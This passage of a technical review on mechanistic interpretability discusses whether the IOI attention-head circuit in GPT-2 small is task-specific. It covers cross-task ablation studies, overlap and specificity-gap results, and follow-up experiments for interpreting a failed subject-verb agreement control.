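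Lan and colleagues also ran ablations across tasks in Llama-2-7B. Ablating the heads they had found for any one of the three sequences made the model fail on 92–100% of double-digit addition and subtraction problems, compared with 20–33% when they ablated random components. They concluded that arithmetic and sequence continuation share circuits. That may be true, but all the prompts in this comparison involved numbers, and the ablation might also have ruined tasks that don't.

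Tasks can share many components without sharing a function. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a small transformer on ten ways of editing strings of symbols, such as copying or reversing them, and found a circuit for each, made up of individual activations rather than whole heads. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they shared divided by the number that appeared in at least one of them. For most pairs, the overlap was between 0.20 and 0.30. It was highest, at 0.36 to 0.42, among the circuits for reversing a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and moving its first symbol to the end.

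These three circuits did worse on one another's tasks than circuits with less overlap did, which suggests that overlapping circuits don't necessarily share a function. The circuit for swapping scored only 27% on reversing, while the reversing circuit scored 96%. By contrast, the circuit for repeating a string scored 90% on copying it.

An average over a whole output can hide a circuit's failure on part of it. The copying circuit matched the full model's predictions on the swapping task quite well overall, with a score of 0.64 out of 1. But copying and swapping give the same output for every symbol except the first and last. On the symbols that differed, the circuit scored 0.01.

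Circuits for different tasks are likely to overlap even more at the level of whole heads and MLP blocks than at the level of individual activations, because two tasks can use different parts of the same block. Li and Subramani, whose ablations are covered in the next section, found that their six task circuits in one model all shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks.

### Why overlap doesn't predict damage

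A head in two circuits may matter far more to one task than to the other. In Merullo and colleagues' experiments, for example, the negative mover had the largest effect of any head on IOI but accounted for only about 1% of the logit difference on Colored Objects.

Other heads may also compensate for the loss. GPT-2 small has several duplicate-token heads outside the IOI circuit. Kissane and colleagues identified head 0.5 as one because nine of its ten main features respond to repeated tokens. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* identifies head 0.2 as another.

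Conversely, two circuits that share no heads may still depend on each other, because a head in one can change the input to heads in the other, and because the method used to trace a circuit can miss components. So even if the IOI circuit shares few heads with the agreement circuit, ablating the IOI heads could still impair agreement.

Measuring the second task directly avoids these problems. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, selected eight heads in Pythia-410M using prompts that contained only long runs of symbols and a question. They then ablated those heads on an ordinary English task that asked whether more reports supported one state of affairs than another. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads matched by layer. The heads were useful beyond the prompts used to select them, but the model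 kept most of its accuracy without them.

### Which control tasks should get worse

The following predictions for GPT-2 small are inferences from the evidence on overlap and individual heads, not experimental results. They assume an experimenter ablates all 26 heads at every position by replacing each head's output with its average over general text.

| Control task | Predicted damage | Main reason |
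|---|---|---|
| Copying a name in a sentence with no repeated name | Large | Name Movers copy names on ordinary text |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Moderate to large | The circuit includes several induction heads, but others remain |
| Continuing a list of numbers or months | Moderate | Head 0.1 matters, but the other important heads remain |
| Recalling a country's capital | Small to moderate | Some movers help with this in GPT-2 Medium |
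| Greater-than | Small | Little overlap apart from induction heads |
| Subject-verb agreement | Small | No known IOI head role involves the subject's number |

Kissane and colleagues found that the two induction heads in layer 5 specialize. Head 5.5, which is in the IOI circuit, responds when a single token matches earlier text, while head 5.1, which is outside it, responds mainly when at least two tokens in a row match. Ablating the circuit should therefore harm the prediction of repeated sequences more when only one token has repeated so far than when several have. Removing head 10.7 may hide some of this damage, since that head normally suppresses repetition.

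Performance on subject-verb agreement should drop perhaps a few points more than it would from ablating random heads, and much less than performance on IOI. Confidence in this prediction is only moderate, because it relies on nobody having found a role for these heads in agreement, and nobody has closely studied all 26 on that task.

Head 0.1 is the most likely source of a larger loss. It is in the first layer, so it can affect every later layer, and it also matters for number sequences. Its features for "of" could be relevant to subjects like "the keys of the cabinet". Three IOI heads are in the last layer, where Kissane and colleagues found mostly grammatical features, so these are the next most likely sources. Head 10.7 should matter less, unless the sentence already contains "is" or "are", in which case it might suppress a correct repetition of the verb.

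If agreement collapses, the experimenter should repeat the ablation but leave the two first-layer heads, 0.1 and 0.10, intact. If agreement then recovers, that would indicate that the damage came from disrupting general early processing, and that the rest of the circuit might still be specific to IOI.

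## What cross-task ablation experiments have found

A few researchers have ablated the circuit for one task and measured the effect on others, and several of their experiments included IOI. The results depend heavily on the kind of component ablated. Ablating whole attention heads and MLP blocks has mostly harmed other tasks about as much as the target task, while ablating individual neurons has mostly harmed the target task more.

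### Six circuits tested on six tasks

Li and Subramani ran the most systematic of these experiments, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction-tuned versions of both, and Qwen3-4B. Their six tasks were IOI, two-digit addition, Boolean logic ("true and (false or true)"), multiple-choice questions about an object's colour (CopyColors), and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. None of these tasks tests grammar, so the study provides no direct evidence about subject-verb agreement.

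For each task, Li and Subramani paired each of 1,000 prompts with a corrupted version that has a different right answer. For IOI, the corrupted version swapped the names of the subject and the indirect object. They then ranked the model's components by their estimated effect on the log-probability of the original answer. A task's circuit consists of the components that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the prompts.

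Patching components one at a time would require a separate run of the model for each, so they used two faster methods. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) gives component $c$ the score

$$\text{score}_c = \Delta_c \cdot \frac{g_c(0) + g_c(0.2) + g_c(0.4) + g_c(0.6) + g_c(0.8)}{5}.$$

Here $\Delta_c$ is the change in the component's activation from the original prompt to the corrupted one. The gradient $g_c(t)$ measures how sensitive the log-probability of the right answer is to the activation, at a fraction $t$ of the way from the corrupted prompt's embeddings to the original's. Relevance patching (RelP) also multiplies a change by a sensitivity, but computes the sensitivity with modified rules meant to approximate real patching more closely.

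They then zero-ablated each circuit, measured accuracy on 200 new prompts per task, and repeated the test with mean ablation. The table gives the specificity gaps in percentage points, averaged over tasks and models. A task's specificity gap is the accuracy it loses when its own circuit is ablated minus the average accuracy it loses when the other circuits are ablated.

| Units in the circuit | Scoring method | Gap with zero ablation | Gap with mean ablation |
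|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

For circuits found with EAP-IG, ablating a task's own heads and MLP blocks lowered its score by less than one point more than ablating another task's did. The claim that a task depends more on its own circuit than on another task's therefore fails for these circuits, and changing the replacement values doesn't change that.

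RelP's average gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where the gap was 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the other three models, it was between −1.0 and 1.1. RelP's circuits of heads and blocks also explained their tasks poorly, which makes a small gap less informative. Ablating them removed only 11% more of the baseline accuracy than ablating random components did, compared with 56% more for EAP-IG.

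### Circuits that include most of the MLP blocks

The EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped heavily, with an average overlap of 0.56 on a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits). The circuits for the two sets of science questions were the most similar, as expected, but circuits for unrelated tasks also shared many components. In Gemma, the circuits for IOI and Boolean logic were identical, so ablating them could not show that either is specific to its task.

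EAP-IG and RelP, applied to the same task in the same model, produced circuits with an overlap of only 0.23. Changing the scoring method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. This is a reason to doubt that either method finds *the* circuit for a task, and it makes the specificity of any one circuit harder to interpret.

These circuits are also very unlike the one that Wang and colleagues found by hand in GPT-2 small, which contains attention heads and no MLP blocks. Li and Subramani's figures imply that the EAP-IG circuit for IOI in Gemma 2 2B has about 22 components, including 21 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the IOI circuit has about 39 attention heads and 21 of the 28 MLP blocks. Ablating circuits like these disables at least three-quarters of the model's MLP blocks, and the model could do few tasks without them. A properly matched random control is also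 impossible in Gemma 2 2B, because only five MLP blocks are outside the circuit.

The RelP results fit this interpretation. In the two Gemma models, where the gap was about 13 points, no RelP circuit contained more than half of the MLP blocks. In the other three models, where the gap was about zero, every RelP circuit except the one for CopyColors contained more than half. Two closely related models are weak evidence, but they suggest that a circuit with few MLP blocks is more likely to be specific. The near-zero gap for EAP-IG therefore does not reliably predict the effect of ablating 26 attention heads while leaving every MLP block intact.

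### Shared and task-only components

Li and Subramani also checked whether the task-specific part of a circuit might be hidden among components that every task uses. For each pair of tasks, they separated the components in both circuits from those in only one, and ablated each set on its own. For this test, they kept only components that appeared in the circuits for all 1,000 prompts.

Ablating the components shared across circuits did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components found only in one task's circuit harmed other tasks about as much as that task, or more. For IOI, CopyColors and Boolean logic, ablating these task-only components did little more harm to the target task than ablating random ones. Excluding the shared components therefore didn't reveal a mechanism specific to IOI.

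Results differed for addition, where ablating the task-only components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, including science questions and IOI. This supports the comparative claim and shows that the test can detect specificity in heads and MLP blocks. It doesn't support the containment claim, because the loss on the other tasks is large. Addition was also specific in most models when Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components.

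The 17 components that all six circuits share in Llama-3.2-3B are 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. Li and Subramani recorded where these heads attend at the end of 16 prompts per task. Head 4.10 mostly attends to the token that marks the beginning of the text, whatever follows it. Head 9.21 divides its attention between that token and the prompt, and in multiple-choice questions it attends especially to the answer labels.

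Head 15.18 is the most instructive of the three. It gives 47% of its attention to the names in IOI sentences, 47% to the truth values in Boolean logic, and 34% to the digits in addition. This pattern suggests that the head picks out whatever the current task is about, although attention alone doesn't establish what a head contributes. Someone who studied it only on IOI sentences could easily conclude that it is specific to names.

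### Neurons and sparse features

The neuron circuits pass the comparative test. They hardly overlap, scoring at most 0.19 for any pair of tasks except the two sets of science questions. But their low consistency scores showed that few of the neurons recur from one prompt to the next. When Li and Subramani required a neuron to appear for 85% of prompts instead of half, almost none qualified. A neuron circuit may therefore be specific to addition but describe only a small part of what the model does on any one sum.

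The gap also depends on circuit size. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons for each prompt instead of the top 10%, the gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points with EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 points with RelP. Researchers who claim that neuron circuits are specific should therefore report how many neurons the circuits include.

They repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features as the units, measuring damage as a share of each task's original accuracy. The average gap was 28.3% for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for heads and MLP blocks. Recurring features made up 17.3% of each prompt's circuit on average, compared with 9.4% for recurring neurons, mostly because of the addition task. The feature circuits were also about a tenth the size, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. So features give a more compact circuit, but in this one model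 they have the same weakness as neurons.

Neither neuron circuits nor feature circuits clearly pass the containment test. For both, ablating a task's own circuit removed all of the accuracy on addition and 55–72% on the three sets of multiple-choice questions, while ablating another task's circuit removed 26–31% on these four tasks. Some of this damage may come from overlap between related tasks, since the two science circuits share many neurons.

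### The results for indirect object identification

The IOI circuit is the exception among the neuron circuits because ablating it left IOI accuracy unchanged. It therefore fails the requirement of necessity, and its specificity can't be assessed because there is no damage to IOI to compare with damage to other tasks.

This exception also lowers the average gap. A task that loses nothing when its own circuit is ablated can't have a gap above zero, so the other five tasks must have averaged at least 35 points with EAP-IG for the overall average to be 29.4.

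The feature experiment may help explain why ablating the IOI circuit did so little harm. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani ablated the 256 features that were in the circuits for at least half of the IOI sentences, and accuracy stayed at 100%. They then ablated the top 10% of features for each sentence, and the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20 nats, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the features common to IOI sentences represent the template, while the features that select the name vary from one sentence to another. This is plausible, since "Mary" and "Alice" probably activate different features. But a separate set of features for every sentence is hardly a circuit for the task, and it would need its own cross-task test.

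Even for heads and MLP blocks, the specificity gap for IOI compares how ablating each of the six circuits affects IOI, so it doesn't show how ablating Wang and colleagues' circuit would affect other tasks. The test of task-only components comes closest to measuring that. In that test, ablating the IOI components harmed other tasks at least about as much as it harmed IOI.

None of these experiments tested the 26 heads in GPT-2 small. Li and Subramani found their circuits with an automatic method, in models at least 15 times larger, and those circuits include MLP blocks or consist entirely of MLP neurons. Given their findings, we can't safely assume that a circuit is specific to a task because it is necessary for it, but we also can't predict from them the result for a circuit of attention heads.

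### Ablating the same heads on four tasks

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Yongzhong Xu ablated only attention heads, which makes the experiment closer to a test of Wang and colleagues' circuit. Xu chose groups of heads by their attention patterns and replaced their outputs with averages. One group consisted of previous-token heads, a type also found in the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small.

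Xu tested four tasks: IOI, greater-than, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and variable binding. In the variable-binding task, the model reads which city each of two people lives in and then has to name the city for one of them. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the previous-token heads were ablated in two of the three models.

| Model | IOI | Greater-than | Continuing a sequence | Variable binding |
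|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | −82 | 0 | −28 | −6 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | +26 | −6 | −58 | −38 |

In Pythia 1B, the ablation nearly eliminated IOI performance, which started at 90.4%, and had no effect on greater-than, which started at 99.6%. An ablation that broadly damaged the model would have harmed both. Using greater-than as the only control task would suggest that these heads are specific to IOI, but performance on sequences fell by 28 points, so one control task is not enough.

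The evidence from Pythia 1B is also close to a double dissociation. Xu found five other heads whose ablation lowered greater-than accuracy by 69 points, while ablating random heads from the same layers did not lower it. The IOI experiments covered four other groups of heads, so they don't show whether ablating those five leaves IOI intact.

Little of this carried over to OLMoE 1B-7B, where ablating the previous-token heads improved IOI by 26 points and harmed the other three tasks. The scoring may explain part of the improvement, because it required the right name to be the most likely next token. The intact OLMoE ranked something other than a name first on about 41% of sentences, and the ablation may have made those predictions less common. In the third model, OLMo 1B, ablating the previous-token heads lowered variable binding by 32 points and greater-than by only 0.2, while IOI improved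 by 6 points.

Xu also reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of IOI sentences and therefore can't do the task. Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%, so Xu's claim about that model needs checking. The three larger models all preferred the right name on more than 99% of sentences.

### Circuits for grammar and for other abilities

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compares the circuits for ten tasks in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five of the tasks, including subject-verb agreement, test formal competence, meaning knowledge of grammar, word forms and word meanings. The other five test functional competence, which covers reasoning, factual knowledge and keeping track of a situation. IOI is in this second group because the model has to track who has the object.

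Neuroscientists have found evidence that the human brain has a language network separate from the regions that handle reasoning. If language models had a similar division, circuits for formal tasks should resemble one another and differ from those for functional tasks.

Hanna and colleagues used EAP-IG to score the connections between components and, for each task, kept the smallest set that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. The resulting circuits were small, and the one for subject-verb agreement contained 0.71% of the model's connections on average. Overlap between circuits was low, with a median of 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. IOI overlapped most with Colored Objects and with a task about which box contains which object, at an average of 0.27 for the three. This agrees with Merullo and colleagues' finding that IOI and Colored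 Objects share components.

They also ran each circuit alone on the other tasks and measured what they call cross-task faithfulness, where a score of 1 would match the full model. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 and 0.05 when they ran a circuit from one group on a task from the other. When they clustered the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed their own cluster.

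These results support using subject-verb agreement as a control for IOI, because the two tasks seem to need different circuits. They don't show that the model could still do agreement with the IOI circuit ablated, because cross-task faithfulness measures whether a circuit is sufficient for another task, not whether it is necessary. Every circuit that Hanna and colleagues found contains all of the model's MLP blocks, which they call an "MLP backbone". The backbone alone can't do agreement, so sharing it does little to raise cross-task faithfulness, but ablating it would probably ruin performance on both tasks.

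The low overlap seems to contradict Li and Subramani's 0.56. This is partly because two circuits can include the same MLP block but use different connections to it. But Hanna and colleagues also found low overlap between most circuits of whole components, so something else must contribute, possibly the difference in scoring. Li and Subramani looked for components that raise the probability of the right answer, which may include those that help the model give any sensible answer. Hanna and colleagues mostly compared right answers with wrong ones, which cancels out the effect of anything that helps both equally.

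### Ablating units that respond to language

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used ablation to look for a language network. They borrowed a procedure that neuroscientists use to find language regions in the brain. They gave ten models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and selected the units that responded much more strongly to the sentences. A unit is one of the numbers in the residual stream after a given layer.

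Setting the top 1% of these units to zero left the models unable to write coherent text. Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog" both when intact and when the same number of random units were ablated. Without its language units, it produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Ablating just 0.125% of the units greatly lowered scores on three benchmarks of grammar and language understanding, while ablating random units had little effect.

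Hanna and colleagues object that this doesn't establish a language network. Zero ablation can disrupt the rest of the model whatever the ablated units do. The selection procedure makes this worse, because some units in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and a search for large differences in activation will tend to pick them. Even rounding these outliers can severely damage a model's performance. A random sample will rarely include any, so comparing against random units doesn't answer the objection. A better control would be random units with equally large activations.

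Hanna and colleagues also criticize Zhang and colleagues (2024) for zeroing a "core linguistic region" of model weights without checking that the harm was confined to language. The criticism applies at least partly to AlKhamissi and colleagues' experiment, because its main comparison was with random units on language benchmarks. AlKhamissi and colleagues concede that a model without its language units can't understand its input and so can't perform any task posed in words. The units are therefore not specific to language tasks by the containment claim, even if the damage is real.

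The same procedure worked less well for narrower abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard and easy arithmetic to find units involved in demanding reasoning, and they also looked for units involved in understanding other people's beliefs. Ablation gave evidence of specialized units for reasoning in three of ten models and for understanding beliefs in four.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) tried to produce particular kinds of language loss. People with Broca's aphasia speak in halting, ungrammatical fragments, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of patients, then zeroed attention heads until a model's version of Cinderella, or its instructions for making a sandwich, resembled the speech of one of these groups. They then restored any heads that didn't need to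 be zeroed.

The search often succeeded, but the two sets of heads overlapped substantially. Within a model, a median of 54% of the smaller set was also in the larger one. The intended type of aphasia also mostly disappeared on new prompts, appearing in only 1 of 184 answers. Instead, the damage hurt performance generally. The median score on 15 short comprehension and repetition questions fell from 8.5 to 4, and the models became less confident of the right answers to questions about history and general facts.

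This matters for tests of the IOI circuit because a deficit can look highly specific on the prompts researchers used to find the heads but turn out to be general damage on other prompts. Comparing targeted damage with random damage doesn't rule this out. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* and found that targeted damage produced more aphasia-like losses. But their clinical scores cover speech, comprehension, repetition and naming, so they can't show whether abilities other than language survived.

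### Evidence of separate subnetworks

Some experiments have found parts of a network that researchers can remove without much effect on its other functions. In *Break It Down* (2023), Lepori and colleagues asked whether networks solve complex tasks by breaking them into subroutines, each handled by a separate subnetwork, or by matching new inputs to learned templates without dividing up the task.

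"Break It Down: Evidence for Structural Compositionality in Neural Networks" used pruning, which removes parts of a network, to isolate a subnetwork for one of a task's two subroutines. If the network is modular, ablating that subnetwork should disable its subroutine and spare the other. This pattern appeared often, in both vision and language models. The experiment is an early and demanding version of the cross-task test, because the two subroutines contribute to the same task and process the same inputs. It shows that part of a neural network can be specific to one subroutine, but it doesn't show that circuits of whole attention heads are specific in this way.

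*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports an ablation test of four of the 16 attention heads in a model's first layer. The researchers chose the four by tracking the variety of their outputs during training, without using ablation. Partway through training, ablating them reduced accuracy on a test task from 98% to 40%, while ablating four other heads in the same layer left it at 98%.

Ablating the four heads harmed general language modelling much less. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose from 3.47 to 3.57. Ablating four control heads raised it to 3.51, and ablating all 16 heads in the layer raised it to 4.10. The four heads therefore seem to matter mainly for the test task, although ablating them increased the loss more than twice as much as ablating the control heads.

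Loss on ordinary text can't replace a direct test of subject-verb agreement. It is an attractive control because it covers many abilities at once, but it is averaged over every token, and only a small share of tokens are verbs whose form depends on the number of the subject. A model could lose the ability to choose between "is" and "are" with only a small rise in its overall loss.

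## What a failed test would show

Suppose ablating the IOI circuit's 26 heads lowers accuracy on subject-verb agreement (SVA) to 50%, which is chance, while ablating matched random heads lowers it by only a few points. That would refute the claim that the circuit is used only for IOI. If performance on both tasks fell equally far, the result would also refute the weaker claim that the ablation harms IOI much more than other tasks.

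Most of Wang and colleagues' findings would still hold. Run on its own, the circuit would still keep 87% of the model's logit difference on IOI. Their account of how the model finds the repeated name and copies the other one would probably hold too, because it is based on what the heads do in IOI sentences, and a head can have another function elsewhere. The claim that the circuit is necessary for IOI would be a little less secure. If the replacement values broke agreement by disrupting later layers, they may have caused some of the damage to IOI in the same way.

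Any further conclusion depends on why agreement collapsed. Six explanations are plausible, and several could be true at once because different heads could fail for different reasons.

A collapse in subject-verb agreement would also be surprising. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) studies four heads in GPT-2 small that earlier work linked to subjects and verbs (2.9, 3.6, 4.3 and 6.0), and none of them is in the IOI circuit. This is only weak evidence, because the earlier work picked heads that attend from a verb back to its subject. They can do this only after the verb is in the text, so they may not be the heads that help choose the verb. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) gives more direct evidence. In a larger model, it reports no circuit whose ablation substantially lowered agreement, perhaps because several circuits redundantly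 work out the subject's number. It therefore makes sense to check ordinary explanations for a collapse first.

### The ablation itself did the damage

Ablating random heads as a control doesn't rule this out. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 MLP neurons that affected its answers. Zeroing them reduced the logit margin between the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had similar effects on rephrased questions and on ten new ones.

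But when Yavuz gave the same neurons their values from other questions about capitals, the margin moved by 1% at most. The neurons' activations were nearly constant, typically varying by 0.12 around a magnitude of 2.53. Zeroing them had removed a fixed signal that the model relies on regardless of the question, so there was no evidence that the neurons carried information specific to Paris.

Attention heads in GPT-2 small may affect subject-verb agreement without carrying the subject's number. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) measured each head's contribution when the subject's number is swapped. For most sentence structures, the effects were split fairly evenly between positive and negative and added up to about zero, which may just be noise. Zeroing the heads gave more consistent effects. If agreement collapsed when the IOI heads were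 zeroed, that would therefore be poor evidence that they carry the subject's number.

To test this explanation, the experimenter should ablate the circuit and the random heads again with several kinds of replacement value. If subject-verb agreement collapses when the heads' outputs are replaced with zeros, but survives when they are replaced with outputs from a matching sentence whose subject has the opposite grammatical number, the model doesn't need number information from these heads.

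As a further check, the experimenter could use Li and Janson's method to find the constants that do the least damage to agreement, then measure IOI with the same constants in place. A constant can't indicate which name is repeated. If IOI performance still drops sharply and agreement remains accurate on new sentences, the circuit passes the test after all.

### The circuit was drawn too wide

The circuit includes eight Backup Name Movers, several of which have unrelated uses on ordinary text, and two first-layer heads that can affect every later layer. Any of these heads could cause the drop in performance on unrelated tasks, even if the rest of the circuit contributes nothing to it.

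GPT-2 small takes so little compute to run that one can ablate every combination of the seven classes of heads, 127 in all, and measure both tasks each time. Ablating only one class at a time can mislead if heads compensate for each other, as the Backup heads do for the Name Movers.

Yavuz did something similar with groups of neurons and found that the groups were usually larger than necessary. Yavuz's questions required two steps, such as getting from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Replacing the activations of 12 neurons with their values on the first-step question often made the model rank "Simba" above "Scar". For the *Lion King* question, four of the 12 were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B.

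With 127 combinations to choose from, one may leave agreement intact by chance when ablated. The experimenter should confirm the result on new sentences and a new control task, and check that the smaller circuit still does IOI. Wang and colleagues' naive circuit of 13 heads, which omits the Backup heads, is a good candidate because nobody chose it with agreement in mind. But if it were ablated, the Backup heads could take over, so IOI performance might not drop much. Omitting them could therefore make the circuit more specific but less necessary for IOI.

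### Both tasks use the same operation

In both IOI and subject-verb agreement, the model has to favour one earlier noun over another, such as "Mary" over "John" or "keys" over "cabinet". The S-Inhibition Heads steer attention away from one of two names, and it's possible that agreement uses the same signal.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that this signal doesn't depend on the names themselves. They replaced the output of S-Inhibition Head 8.10 with a vector along a single direction taken from the head's weights. Scaling the vector one way made Name Mover 9.9 avoid the first name, and scaling it the other way made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was repeated. The signal is a kind of pointer to a position in a list, which in principle could be as useful for common nouns as for names.

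Swapping activations between the tasks would test whether agreement uses the same signal as IOI. The experimenter would record the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs at the end of an IOI sentence that repeats the first name, then insert them at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet". If the tasks share the signal, the model should attend less to "keys" and prefer "is". With outputs from a sentence that repeats the second name, it should still prefer "are".

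*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows that the second of those swaps is an essential control. The paper studies heads that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct uses to add and subtract clock times. The evidence for these heads looked strong. Ablating five of them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. Restoring the most important head's activations in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

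Quirke then moved that head's activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209. Activations from a prompt that required the *same* operation as the target raised it by more, 1.338, so the swap had moved general context between the prompts rather than the instruction to add. Quirke also recommends swaps between prompts that have the same answer but need different operations, and random swaps of matching size.

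A failed swap would be only weak evidence against a shared operation, though a successful one would be good evidence for it. Quirke tried such swaps in about eight of the 15 combinations of three models and five kinds of task, and found no clean transfer from any of the attention heads tested. Heads may be a poor place to look for operations that still work after a swap.

Tasks can also share the way they produce answers. Li and colleagues note that their own two tasks both have yes-or-no answers, so heads that help with both might only be helping to choose between "yes" and "no". IOI and agreement have different kinds of answers, so this is less of a worry than it would be for two multiple-choice tasks.

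### The heads are general infrastructure

Perhaps nearly every task depends on these heads. Li and Subramani suggest this is true of MLP blocks, which plausibly store knowledge and convert tokens into a form that later layers can use. The IOI circuit has no MLP blocks, but its two first-layer heads could play a similar role. Africa's agreement circuit includes another first-layer head, 0.8, that spreads its attention over all the earlier words, so agreement may well depend on general early processing.

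Measuring many tasks would distinguish infrastructure from a shared operation. If the heads are infrastructure, ablating them should also reduce performance on factual recall and greater-than, and should raise loss on ordinary text much more than ablating random heads does. If IOI and agreement share an operation, performance should drop only on tasks that use that operation.

*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) measures side effects at three levels, which would suit this experiment well:

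- Other contexts that call for the same words. For IOI, these would be different kinds of sentence that should continue with "Mary".
- Random contexts, where the measure is how much the model's whole distribution over next tokens changes.
- The likelihood of Wikipedia text, along with scores on standard benchmarks.

Agreement might also be an unusually fragile task. Mechanistic Validity explains how to read a dissociation matrix, in which each row is an ablated circuit and each column is a task. Large losses across a row suggest that many tasks share that circuit, while large losses down a column suggest that the task relies on processing spread across the model. Testing only the IOI circuit gives a single row, so the experimenter should also ablate another circuit, such as the greater-than circuit, and measure agreement again.

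### One head has several separate functions

A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Li and Subramani point out that two tasks that rely on different features in the same head will share that head. Ablating it harms both tasks, even though they use different features.

This calls for ablating parts of a head. The matrix that determines what a head writes into the residual stream is a sum of simpler pieces:

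$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{64} s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each piece reads from the stream along one direction, $u_i$, and writes to it along another, $v_i$, with strength $s_i$. Setting a single $s_i$ to zero removes one piece and leaves the other 63 working. (Ablating single neurons would serve the same purpose in an MLP block, but the IOI circuit has none.)

Merullo and colleagues used the weights alone to find which of the 64 pieces of each S-Inhibition Head best matched the input of Name Mover 9.9. In head 8.6, the best piece scored five standard deviations above the average one. They then removed the best piece from each head in turn and measured how much more the Name Mover attended to "Mary" than to the first "John". This preference fell by 7–14% for each head except 7.3, where it barely changed. So a single piece can carry a measurable share of a head's signal.

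In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) examined individual directions within Name Mover 9.6. One separates names from action words like "went", another responds to names generally, and a third responds 20–25 times as strongly to the first token of a text as to any other. That third direction also appears in other heads, including Name Mover 10.0, and presumably has little to do with indirect objects. When Ahmad and colleagues kept only about 9% of the model's directions, IOI accuracy was 70%, compared with 79% for the intact model.

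If superposition is the explanation, ablating only the directions that matter for IOI, across all 26 heads, should ruin IOI but leave agreement intact. Ahmad and colleagues caution that their method doesn't establish what each direction causes, so the ablation is needed even where a direction's role looks obvious. The ablation should also be compared with ablating random directions from the same heads, because removing less of a head will do less damage.

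A failed test would be hard to interpret. The pieces in the sum are orthogonal, but features in superposition need not be, so two functions could overlap within a single piece. Removing that piece would harm both tasks, whether or not they shared an operation.

Finer units have a cost as well, since Li and Subramani's neuron circuits varied much more from one prompt to the next.

### The control task was not unrelated

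After a failed test, the explanation that agreement was related to IOI all along deserves attention only if there is evidence for it other than the failure itself.

How similar two tasks sound is a poor guide to how much their circuits overlap. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* compared the parts of GPT-2 small that compute whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural with those that compute the same for the noun a later word refers back to. The tasks sound almost the same, but their circuits overlapped very little, even though both were in the same block.

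A better approach is to change the control task to remove the supposed connection. If the connection is that both tasks involve choosing between two nouns, the experimenter can test "The keys" instead of "The keys to the cabinet". Accuracy on subject-verb agreement should then recover if that connection explains the failure. The experimenter should also write down a rule for what counts as unrelated and test new tasks that satisfy it. If the model still performs those tasks after the ablation, the result supports a narrower claim about a family of tasks. If it fails them too, agreement was a fair control.

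### How to reword the claim

A failed test would rule out the claim that the 26 heads are specific to IOI, unless the ablation was flawed. The claim that should replace it would depend on the results of the follow-up experiments.

| Explanation supported | What a researcher could claim |
|---|---|
| The ablation did the damage | "Agreement collapses under this ablation method, but not under less disruptive ones." The verdict on specificity should come from the better method. |
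| The circuit was too wide | "IOI relies on this smaller set of heads, which agreement does not need." |
| Shared operation | "These heads steer the model away from one of two nouns, which it needs for both IOI and agreement." |
| General infrastructure | "IOI depends on these heads, as do most of the tasks we tested." |
| Superposition | "These directions within the heads are specific to IOI relative to agreement. The heads are not." |
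| Related control task | "The circuit serves tasks that require a choice between earlier nouns, including IOI." |

A shared operation would be the most interesting outcome, because we could then describe the circuit by what its heads do rather than by the task used to find it.

### Another circuit might pass

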